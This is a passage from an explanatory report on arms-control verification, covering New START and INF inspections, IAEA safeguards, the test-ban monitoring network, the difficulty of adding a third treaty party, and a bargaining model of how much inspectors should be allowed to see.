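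Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. Russia then had one hour to ensure that nobody there took missiles away, opened silo doors or started adding or removing warheads. The escorts also had to say how many of the base's deployed missiles were present. If fewer than half were, the team could choose another base served by the same point of entry, or go home without using up an inspection.

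Russia had to get the team to the base within 24 hours of the inspectors naming it. There the escorts handed over a written list of how many warheads were on each deployed missile. The team leader chose one missile to check only after receiving the list. So Russia had committed to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would pick, and it couldn't correct a false entry afterwards.

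The escorts then drove the inspectors to the silo, which could be far from the base's main buildings. The inspectors could confirm the silo's position with a satellite receiver and watch from no more than 50 metres away as the crew opened it and removed the missile's front section. The crew could prepare the front section in a room out of the inspectors' sight, but the inspectors first looked over the room and then watched or sealed its exits. They also checked that nobody had left a warhead behind.

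Finally, the inspectors counted the warheads, which the crew had covered to keep their design secret. Each inspector could look for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away. If the list gave three warheads, the inspectors should have seen three covered shapes. If Russia said that another object on the front section was not nuclear, it had to convince the inspectors, and it could use a neutron detector to do so. The inspectors recorded the result in a report, and the team left Russia within a day of returning to the point of entry.

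Ivan Oelrich argues, in a passage quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011), that the visits were meant to test the data exchange, not to survey the whole force. Although one missile is a tiny sample of a force of hundreds, a state that had lied about many missiles would have run the risk at every visit that inspectors would pick a false entry.

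START had allowed 28 inspections a year, so critics saw New START's 18 as a retreat. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that New START gave almost twice as many inspections per facility. If each visit counts once, New START allowed 18 inspections for 35 Russian sites, or 0.51 per site, which is only about 30% more than START's 0.40 (28 inspections for 70 sites). New START's rate is twice START's if each Type One inspection counts as two. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that it should, because a Type One inspection did work that had taken two visits under START.

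### Watching a factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 used a different kind of inspection, in which each country stationed inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and checked the traffic leaving it. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah.

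Votkinsk was chosen because its factory had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages, so a satellite photograph of a canister on a railway wagon would not have shown which one was inside.

Inspectors monitoring a plant's gates can check every vehicle large enough to carry the banned item, so they don't need to know what goes on inside. This works only if the item is bulky, the exits are few and the inspectors know which factory to watch. Gate monitoring would not have revealed a second, secret factory.

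American monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START and ended when that treaty expired in December 2009. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START, said the original worry about large numbers of spare missiles had not proved genuine. By then the United States had also been counting Russian missiles for fifteen years. New START replaced the American monitors at the plant with the 48-hour notice.

### What reciprocity does

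Nearly everything in New START applied equally to both sides. They had the same limits, the same quota of 18 inspections and the same maximum number of inspectors, and each paid for the meals and lodging of the other's inspectors. When the US Senate debated the treaty in 2010, some critics said that it gave the United States too little information, while others said that the same provisions gave Russia too much. Because each side received one inspection for every one it allowed, neither government had to work out what an inspection was worth.

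Complaints went to a Bilateral Consultative Commission made up only of the two governments. If they disagreed about whether a new weapon came under the treaty, they had to discuss it there, but the owner could deploy the weapon in the meantime. Each side kept cooperating mainly because it knew the other could stop too. In the first eleven months, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17.

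Reciprocity also made the system easy to end. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted them. In August 2022 Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. It was in effect claiming that it could no longer carry out the inspections it was due in return. The treaty did allow exemptions, but the US government had understood them to be for rare cases, such as a natural disaster at a base.

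In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty altogether. Russia kept to the warhead ceilings and did not withdraw, according to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, but inspections and notifications ended. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

### The end of New START and what each side can still see

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not mention inspections. The United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Axios reported that day that negotiators had discussed observing the limits anyway. The Federation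 of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that neither president had agreed to this and that Axios did not say whether it would include verification.

Both countries can still use satellites to see silo fields, submarines in port, bombers on runways and most new construction, but they can no longer check how many warheads are on each missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could add hundreds of warheads to missiles already in service, and from orbit this work could look much like routine maintenance. Old declarations still help, but they become less useful as either side moves or replaces missiles. *After New START* (2026) also makes the general point that satellite images do not give the confidence that inspections gave.

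The legal protection for New START monitoring has also lapsed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if an early-warning satellite suddenly goes blind, analysts may now suspect an attack has begun. The treaty's promise not to interfere with monitoring had given both sides a reason to look for a more innocent explanation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits, bring back data exchanges and notifications, and rely on modern satellites instead of on-site inspections. This is close to the SALT II model, with better satellite imagery. It would probably work well for verifying launcher limits, but each side would largely have to trust the other's declarations about warheads.

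### Why a third party is hard to add

President Trump wants the next agreement to include China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, has argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer makes sense, according to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps toward limits. Xi did leave out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. But Trump said that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000.

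Ceilings are the hardest part of a three-way treaty. Equal ceilings at the old level of 1,550 deployed warheads would encourage China to build up, since its whole arsenal may only pass 1,000 by 2035, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. Ceilings based on what each country has now would keep China permanently in third place. China has called a three-way treaty unfair and unrealistic while the gap is so large.

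Even if all three had equal arsenals, the problem would remain. Unlike two states, which can match each other, three states cannot each match the other two combined. If their ceilings are *a*, *b* and *c*, the first state wants *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and the second wants *b* ≥ *a* + *c*. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so the third state's ceiling would have to be zero. This matters only if a state expects the other two to act together. The Pentagon worries about that, according to *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026), while Russia and China are not trying to deter each other.

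Inspection quotas raise the same difficulty. If three states kept New START's 18 visits a year in each direction between each pair, every state would receive 36 visits a year. A country with ten sites would get more than three visits per site, while one with 35 would get about one. Scaling visits to the number of sites would fix that, but the smaller power would then make many more visits than it received. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who handled treaties at Russia's defence ministry, objected to this when Averre interviewed him. If Russia inspects Britain's few nuclear submarines, he asked, "do they get to inspect our entire arsenal?" He also argued that adding China should mean adding Britain, France, India and Pakistan, since each country has its own rivals.

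Satellite monitoring is less of an obstacle with China than it would be with most third parties, because China has many satellites of its own. Pakistan, for example, would depend far more on what others chose to tell it. But sharing intelligence would be awkward even among the United States, Russia and China. The United States might need to convince China that an accusation against Russia was true, and showing China the images would reveal the capabilities of American satellites to a country they also monitor. The three would also have to decide whether China may learn what American inspectors counted in a Russian silo.

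China would also join without the shared history that let the United States and Russia relax their checks. The United States could give up monitoring the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant because it already had fifteen years of Russian declarations and of inspections in Russia. It has no similar record for Chinese missiles, so it would probably want something closer to the intrusive checks of START, and China would be opening its bases to inspectors for the first time.

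Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, suggested before the Shenzhen summit that the three leaders agree on a broad framework for disarmament talks, with no ceilings or timetable. That would avoid these problems for now because there would be nothing to verify. Separate two-party treaties are another possibility, since each pair could set its own quotas and keep its own secrets. But the treaties would not be fully independent, because the number of warheads the United States is willing to give up in a treaty with Russia depends partly on how many China is building.

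## Monitoring many parties through a common inspectorate

According to the IAEA, a core group of more than 275 inspectors checks how 190 states use their nuclear material. Nearly all belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty counts the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states, and every other party promises not to make nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards. Much of what the inspectors see is ordinary industry, such as power reactors and fuel factories. New START inspectors could count missiles one by one, but uranium moves through a fuel factory as gas, powder and pellets, and some of it ends up as scrap, so the IAEA has to keep accounts of the material as well as inspect it.

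### From agreement to yearly conclusion

A state first concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The NPT obliges non-nuclear-weapon states to do this, but inspectors have no rights until the agreement is in force. Likewise, the procedures in an older IAEA rulebook, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), bind a state only once an agreement incorporating them enters into force. Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities.

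The state then declares its nuclear material in an initial report and describes each facility, including the layout, the routes that material takes and the points where the operator measures it. Inspectors walk through the building to see whether it matches the description, and they come back later to look for changes. An unexplained pipe, for example, could be a way to take material out without measuring it.

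From then on, the operator keeps accounts, the state forwards them to the IAEA in Vienna, and inspectors check them. For each accounting period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 40,000 kg of uranium, receives 100,000 kg, ships 98,000 kg and has 41,950 kg at the end. Then 50 kg are unaccounted for. Some gap is normal, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes and filters, so analysts must decide whether measurement error could explain the gap. At a large plant they may not be able to tell. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

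Seals and cameras make up for some of this. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors know that nobody has opened it since their last visit, so they needn't measure the contents again. A camera above a pond of used fuel records whether anyone brings in a transport cask. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

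During an inspection, the team compares the operator's books with the state's reports, counts items, and weighs or measures a random selection of them. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories examine for microscopic particles. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5% and the cloth picks up particles enriched to 60%, the state has to explain the discrepancy. Such particles are hard to clean away and can reveal past work. The IAEA collected 600 of these environmental samples in 2023, along with 565 samples of nuclear material.

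In Vienna, a group of specialists evaluates each state as a whole. They compare its declarations with inspection results, satellite images, published information and anything other governments have passed on. They look for inconsistencies, such as imports of equipment that no declared plant would need.

The staff then draw a conclusion about each state for the year and report to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency. The board decides whether a state has broken its agreement and can report that state to the UN Security Council. When the staff find "no indication" of diversion, they conclude that the material stayed in peaceful use. That conclusion is more reassuring when they were able to examine more.

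### Turning a worry into an inspection schedule

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* states that the official aim of safeguards is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The IAEA had to quantify "significant" and "timely" to plan inspections.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". A timeliness goal is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one such quantity. The agency derived the goals from estimates of how long a state would need to turn each type of material into bomb components.

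| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks; 7–10 days if already metal | one month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks; 7–10 days if already metal | one month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | three months |
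| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year |

A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so its total weight depends on the enrichment. It is about 28 kg at 90% enrichment and about 42 kg at 60%.

The goals set how often inspectors visit and how thoroughly they check (IAEA, 2025). In the simplest case, inspectors check a store of highly enriched uranium every month, a pond of used fuel every three months, and a stock of low-enriched uranium once a year. They can visit without anyone accusing the state of anything. This matters in a treaty with many parties, because a board of 35 governments would find it hard to agree each month on whom to suspect. A fixed goal also makes it obvious when a check is late. In July 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the agency told Iran that verification of its highly enriched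 uranium was already overdue (IAEA, 2026).

The numbers are conventions, not physical limits. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. The one-month goal is also longer than the estimated time needed to turn metal into bomb components, so a state that took metal just after an inspection could finish the components before the next one. Monthly visits are probably a compromise between early warning and the burden on inspectors and states.

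This schedule covers only material that inspectors know about, so the IAEA has added a second step, described in its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). For each state, analysts list the ways it could get material for a weapon. A state might, for example, take low-enriched uranium from a declared factory and enrich it further in a secret plant, or it might build every stage in secret. Experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that analysts would make the same assumptions about every state.

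The analysts then estimate how long each route would take and class it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). Short routes and those that use sensitive material get the most inspection effort. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

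Tailoring inspections to each state makes technical sense but weakens the claim that all states are treated the same. Russia and others objected that politics could influence the choice of targets. The IAEA answers that it applies the same standards to all states, and that inspections differ because capabilities do. That answer is more convincing when the differences are based on capabilities, which experts can estimate, than when they are based on tips from other governments, which the accused state usually can't examine.

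### Parties with different duties

The parties to New START had the same quotas and the same limits, whereas states under IAEA safeguards have very unequal duties.

The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements. Each state gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency picks a few to inspect. It may choose a facility to try out new equipment, or to check material before export, which saves effort in the country that receives it. A state may withdraw material from safeguards if its agreement allows that.

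India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. They have item-specific safeguards agreements, which cover only particular facilities, material and equipment. These safeguards are often in place because a foreign supplier insisted on them. Pakistan has ten such agreements.

States with little or no nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol to their comprehensive agreement. The protocol suspends most of the agreement's detailed procedures. The original 1974 version suspended even the requirement for an initial report and the right to inspect. In 2005 the Board of Governors restored both in a revised text and made states that have or plan to build a nuclear facility ineligible for the protocol. In mid-2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original.

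The latest full breakdown is for 2024. The table combines figures from the IAEA and JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency. The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

| Agreement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
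| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 1 | None (original small quantities protocol) |
| Comprehensive only | 31 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive only | 14 | None (original small quantities protocol) |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allowed |
| Item-specific | 3 | Material and items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities |

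Three more NPT members had no safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA drew no conclusion for them. North Korea is also missing from the 190 because inspectors have not been able to work there since April 2009.

The IAEA thus drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states, but the conclusions vary greatly in strength. Only the conclusion in the first row covers the whole country. For the five nuclear-weapon states, the conclusion is based on ten facilities in all, although the United States alone has more than ninety power reactors. The conclusion for Israel excludes the reactor at Dimona, where outside analysts believe Israel made plutonium for weapons.

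Changes from year to year can also be misleading. The number of states with a conclusion covering only declared material fell from 107 in 2023 to 92 in 2024 because the IAEA stopped drawing conclusions for states with the original small quantities protocol. For years it had drawn them even though it could not demand an initial report from those states or inspect them. Saudi Arabia was one of these states until it gave up its protocol in 2024.

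For 2025, the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful activities, and had not finished evaluating 63 others with an Additional Protocol. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) gives these figures and adds that the agency could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

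### What the Additional Protocol added

A comprehensive agreement entitles the IAEA to check that a state's declaration is complete, but gives it few means of doing so. Inspectors mostly go to declared sites and follow declared material. In 1991 they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection, and in 1997 the Board of Governors approved a Model Additional Protocol.

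A state that brings the Additional Protocol into force has to report not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, and exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit these places and take environmental samples. These visits, called complementary access, usually require 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site. Inspectors can also ask to go to an undeclared location to resolve a question or inconsistency.

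The IAEA draws its broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities, only for states with an Additional Protocol in force. Reaching that conclusion can take many years. Morocco's protocol entered into force in 2011, but the agency first drew the conclusion for 2024. The agency also has to renew the conclusion every year. It could not do so for Ukraine in 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material.

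In return, the IAEA can inspect a state's declared plants less often once it is more confident that the state has no secret one. A reactor's used fuel, for example, is less of a concern if the state has nowhere to extract the plutonium from it. In 2024, the agency applied this lighter regime to 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion.

In mid-2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. The European Union calls a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an Additional Protocol the current verification standard, but states can refuse the protocol.

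Brazil has said it will accept no further duties until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. It also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. Argentina shares a safeguards agreement with Brazil, so moving alone would be awkward. Egypt objects to more obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021, so the extra access became something it could offer or withhold.

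The number of states without an Additional Protocol exaggerates the gap. At the end of 2023, the IAEA was applying comprehensive agreements without an Additional Protocol in 45 states, but 34 of them had a small quantities protocol. Many of these were small countries, such as Tuvalu and Bhutan, whose officials may have had more pressing work. The other eleven included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Syria. Refusals by a few states with large nuclear programmes matter more than refusals by dozens of states with none, though a country with no declared programme could in principle host a secret one.

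### Why the workload follows material more than membership

Most members of a large treaty may add very little work. In mid-2025, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force had small quantities protocols. At the end of 2023, the IAEA applied comprehensive agreements in 181 states. It had tailored inspection plans for 135 of them, and those 135 held 97% of the nuclear material in the 181 states. Seventy of the 135 had small quantities protocols and so held little material, which means the other 65 held nearly all of that 97%.

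The agency carried out 3,136 field verifications in 2023 at 1,367 facilities and other locations, an average of 2.3 per location. The average per state was about 17, but hardly any state gets close to that number, since many get no visit in a typical year and a country with a large nuclear industry may get hundreds.

An undated IAEA brochure on the American Nuclear Society's website gives figures from some years earlier. From then to 2023, the number of states with safeguards agreements in force rose 4%, from 183 to 190, while the amount of material under safeguards rose 11%, from 212,814 to 235,939 significant quantities. Recent newcomers such as Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau and Micronesia all have small quantities protocols, so almost all the growth in material came from states that already had agreements.

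Inspections continue after a plant closes, until the IAEA confirms that it can no longer be used. The amount of inspection work also depends on the type of plant. A power reactor holds fuel in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, but a reprocessing plant handles plutonium in solution, which takes far more measurement.

Poor administration in member states can also add to the IAEA's work. Some states have never set up the national accounting system that a comprehensive agreement requires, and others have officials with too little authority over the companies they supervise. The IAEA then has to follow up on missing reports and train people. The pilot of its training programme for such states covered seven countries and took 96 visits and courses over two years. This problem hardly arises between two nuclear powers, so it is one source of work that does grow with membership.

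The number of field verifications by the IAEA has stayed fairly steady, while its use of satellite images has grown. The agency carried out more than 3,150 verifications in 2024, at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations. Xinhua reported nearly 3,000 in 2025, in 191 states, although 191 appears to be the number of states with agreements in force, including North Korea. The agency acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025, an increase of nearly 60%.

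### Why common inspectorates rely on remote monitoring

In the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms control agreements, common bodies use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of reciprocal inspectors. A large gap is to be expected, but only 21 of the 99 compliance mechanisms belong to common bodies, so a few cases could change the ratio considerably.

The IAEA uses remote monitoring partly because it is short of inspectors. Field verification took 14,302 calendar days in 2023, including travel and rest, or about four and a half days per activity. A camera works every day of the year without an inspector having to travel, and if it sends its data to Vienna, one analyst can review several plants in different countries. The IAEA monitored 165 facilities this way in 2023, compared with 137 in the earlier brochure.

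A state may also find a permanent camera easier to accept from an international agency than from a rival. A Russian camera inside an American missile base would send pictures straight to Russian military intelligence. The IAEA promises to keep what it sees confidential, and even a plant owner who doubts that promise has less to fear from an IAEA camera than from a rival's.

But the kind of site probably explains much of the difference. Nuclear plants process material around the clock, and a theft could happen on any day, so continuous recording is useful there. New START inspectors wanted to know how many warheads were on a missile, which a camera outside the silo could not have shown. Two states that agreed to monitor each other's enrichment plants might well choose cameras too.

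Remote equipment has to resist tampering. The IAEA puts cameras in sealed housings and has them mark their data electronically so that analysts can tell if somebody has altered the pictures. These protections don't help if the host removes the camera. In June 2022 Iran removed the equipment that the agency had installed to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Inspectors who return later can't recover the record of what happened while the equipment was gone.

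### One sensor network for every party

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, takes remote monitoring furthest. Its International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities around the world when complete, and most are already working. These include 170 seismic stations that record ground vibrations, 11 hydroacoustic stations that detect sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and about half of them are also meant to detect radioactive gases. Sixteen laboratories analyse the samples.

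The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna. Seismic waves from an explosion reach different stations at different times, and analysts use those differences to work out where it happened. They can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by the pattern of waves, but not a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. Radioactive gas leaking from the site can show that an explosion was nuclear. More than twenty seismic stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, which had a yield below a kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon, which analysts traced to the test.

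The number of parties has almost no effect on the size of this network, because the network has to cover the whole planet. An agreement among ten states would have needed much the same stations as one among nearly 190, and a new party creates no new inspection schedule. The network also covers states outside the treaty. It detected all six announced tests by North Korea, which has never signed.

Every member state can receive the raw data as well as the centre's analysis, so a government with its own seismologists can repeat the work. Under IAEA safeguards, most governments see only the agency's conclusions. The centre leaves members to judge whether a state has broken the treaty. Poor countries can get the same data as rich ones but may lack the experts to interpret it. A state with better sensors of its own may also have information that the shared network does not provide.

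All this works because a nuclear explosion sends signals across borders. A centrifuge hall gives off very little that distant sensors can detect, so the IAEA has to put cameras inside. Even explosions can escape notice if they are very small, or if a state muffles them by setting them off in a large underground cavity.

The treaty allows on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council vote for them. No such inspection has taken place because the treaty is not in force. All 44 states that it names must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The sensors have been running provisionally since the late 1990s with the cooperation of the host countries, but inspectors can't enter a state's territory under the treaty until those nine states ratify it.

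## Limiting what inspectors learn and judging whether to trust them

Inspectors who enter a country see more than the treaty requires them to check. A team that counts tanks at a base also learns how well guarded the base is and what else is there. A compliant state may therefore have good reason to keep inspectors out, and the other parties may be unable to tell whether it is cheating.

### A model of two states

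*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this problem as bargaining between two states. State B could secretly build a new weapon, and state A wants to prevent that. In each period they divide something they both want, worth 1 in total. A can make B an offer or turn to conflict, which covers any costly response, from an arms race to air strikes or an invasion. Under an arms control deal, A makes B better offers as long as A sees no sign that B is arming.

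Suppose first that B admits no inspectors and A relies on its own intelligence. A deal is possible if and only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*)

- *δ* is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with this one.
- *λ* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- *τ* is the chance that A detects the work if it has not yet produced the weapon.
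- *S* is the surplus, the total value that the two states save by having a deal.
- *k* is what one period of secret work costs B.
- *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon.
- *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses before it has the weapon.

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating. B loses its share of the benefits if A detects the work, and also if the work succeeds, since A then finds out anyway. The right side is B's expected gain from the weapon, minus its cost.

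For example, let *δ* be 0.9, so that a peace worth 1 per period is worth 10 in total. Without a deal, A and B enter a conflict worth 5.5 to A and 4 to B, so *S* is 0.5. The weapon would raise B's payoff from conflict from 4 to 7. Secret work lowers B's payoff by 0.2 per period and has a 20% chance of success. The right side is then 0.34 and the left side is 0.09 + 0.36*τ*, so A needs at least a 69% chance of detecting the work in each period. If its satellites and spies can't provide that, A and B can't reach a deal without inspectors.

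Inspectors raise *τ*. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors did nothing else, some deal would always be possible, however tempted B was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of any cheating immediately and could respond as it would have without a deal, while both sides saved the cost of an arms race.

But inspectors may also learn things that would help A in a conflict. Let *W*ₐ be what A could expect from a conflict after its inspectors had seen inside B. A deal with inspectors has to meet a second condition:

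1 + *δW*ₐ − *k* + *δ*[*λW* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

The left side adds what A could gain by using its new knowledge against B to what B could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. (The 1 is the current period, which they have already divided.) The right side is the total benefit of peace. If the left side is larger, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

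In the example, the second condition holds only if *W*ₐ is at most about 5.62. If inspectors detect secret work 95% of the time, a deal is possible when access raises A's prospects in a conflict from 5.5 to 5.6, but not when it raises them to 5.7. The numbers are invented, and the margin would be wider if conflict did more harm to the two states. Still, the example shows that a small military advantage can rule out a deal that inspectors could otherwise verify very well.

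Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In an appendix, they add that B would keep inspectors out even if everyone already knew it was arming, because doing so protects it in a conflict. Refusing inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it may seem.

### What governments feared between the wars and in the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three cases. In two of them, rival governments negotiated directly. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships in treaties signed in Washington and London. Neither treaty provided for inspections, and none were needed because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about a new one "from one source or another".

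The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made passenger aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked such limits. Allied supervisors had checked limits like these in Germany after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought it had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home, because they would have found its military stocks dangerously low. France relied on a British promise of help against Germany, and Britain worried that France might stop believing it if it learned about the shortages. The United States feared that Japan would discover too much about American defences in the Philippines.

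During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the SALT I talks a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites, which had made inspectors unnecessary. But the missiles had changed too. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. By the early 1970s, its long-range missiles stood in silos that looked nothing like a space centre, which would have made them easier to count even without better satellites.

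In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in American weapons plants. In the second round, from 1985, the United States proposed close monitoring of a single factory. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of missiles that weren't banned.

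These changes made inspections less risky, as the model requires. But Coe and Vaynman also report that Soviet leaders had come to think their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. A leadership that wanted a treaty for other reasons might have reached the same judgment. This difficulty affects the evidence generally. Nobody can measure how much a state would lose by admitting inspectors, so Coe and Vaynman have to infer it from what officials said at the time.

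### Technology that is hard to distinguish

Inspectors need less access when military and civilian versions of a technology look different. How much they learn by accident depends more on how widely a country uses the technology. For example, a warship is easy to recognise, but inspectors looking for one in a shipyard may also see commercial vessels and other naval projects that the shipyard's owner wants to hide.

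| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships, tanks |
| Military use hard to recognise | Uranium enrichment | Satellites, drones |

Enrichment plants use the same machines to make reactor fuel and bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside. But most of these plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so an inspector who visits one learns little about tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why so many states have accepted IAEA safeguards.

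Inspections risk revealing the most when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried several times, without success, to agree on a ban on weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. Inspectors might have been able to determine whether a spacecraft was a weapon by examining it before launch. In 1984, however, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems.

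AI probably has both problems, because military and civilian developers use much the same chips and software, and AI is spreading through most industries and armed forces. Inspectors would need less access to verify an agreement that only counted chips than one that restricted how they were used.

### How many parties change the problem

Coe and Vaynman's model has only two states, so extending it to many goes beyond what they prove. With more parties, the inspected state has to consider everyone who might obtain what inspectors learn. One dangerous rival may be enough to make it refuse inspections, even if every other member is harmless. A state may also have secrets to keep from its allies, as Britain's worry about France shows.

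Coe and Vaynman think a common inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off by telling a state's rivals only whether it is complying. The state would have to trust the inspectorate to keep its secrets, and its rivals would have to trust the inspectorate to report a violation.

Suppose 35 governments each have an independent 1% chance per year of obtaining an inspectorate's data. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.99³⁵, or about 30%. The inspectors also come from many countries. In 1967, before the NPT was signed, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage.

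Parties that doubt the inspectorate will report honestly will expect a lower chance of hearing about a violation. If inspectors would find a violation 90% of the time but the inspectorate would report it clearly in only 70% of those cases, the other parties have a 63% chance of hearing about it, which would be too low to support a deal in the numerical example above. Giving the parties more of the evidence would reassure them, but it would also reveal more of the inspected state's secrets.

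### Ways to show less

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for it. Under the convention, a party that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection at short notice. The host may then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may let inspectors choose only a few rooms to see at random, and it may restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

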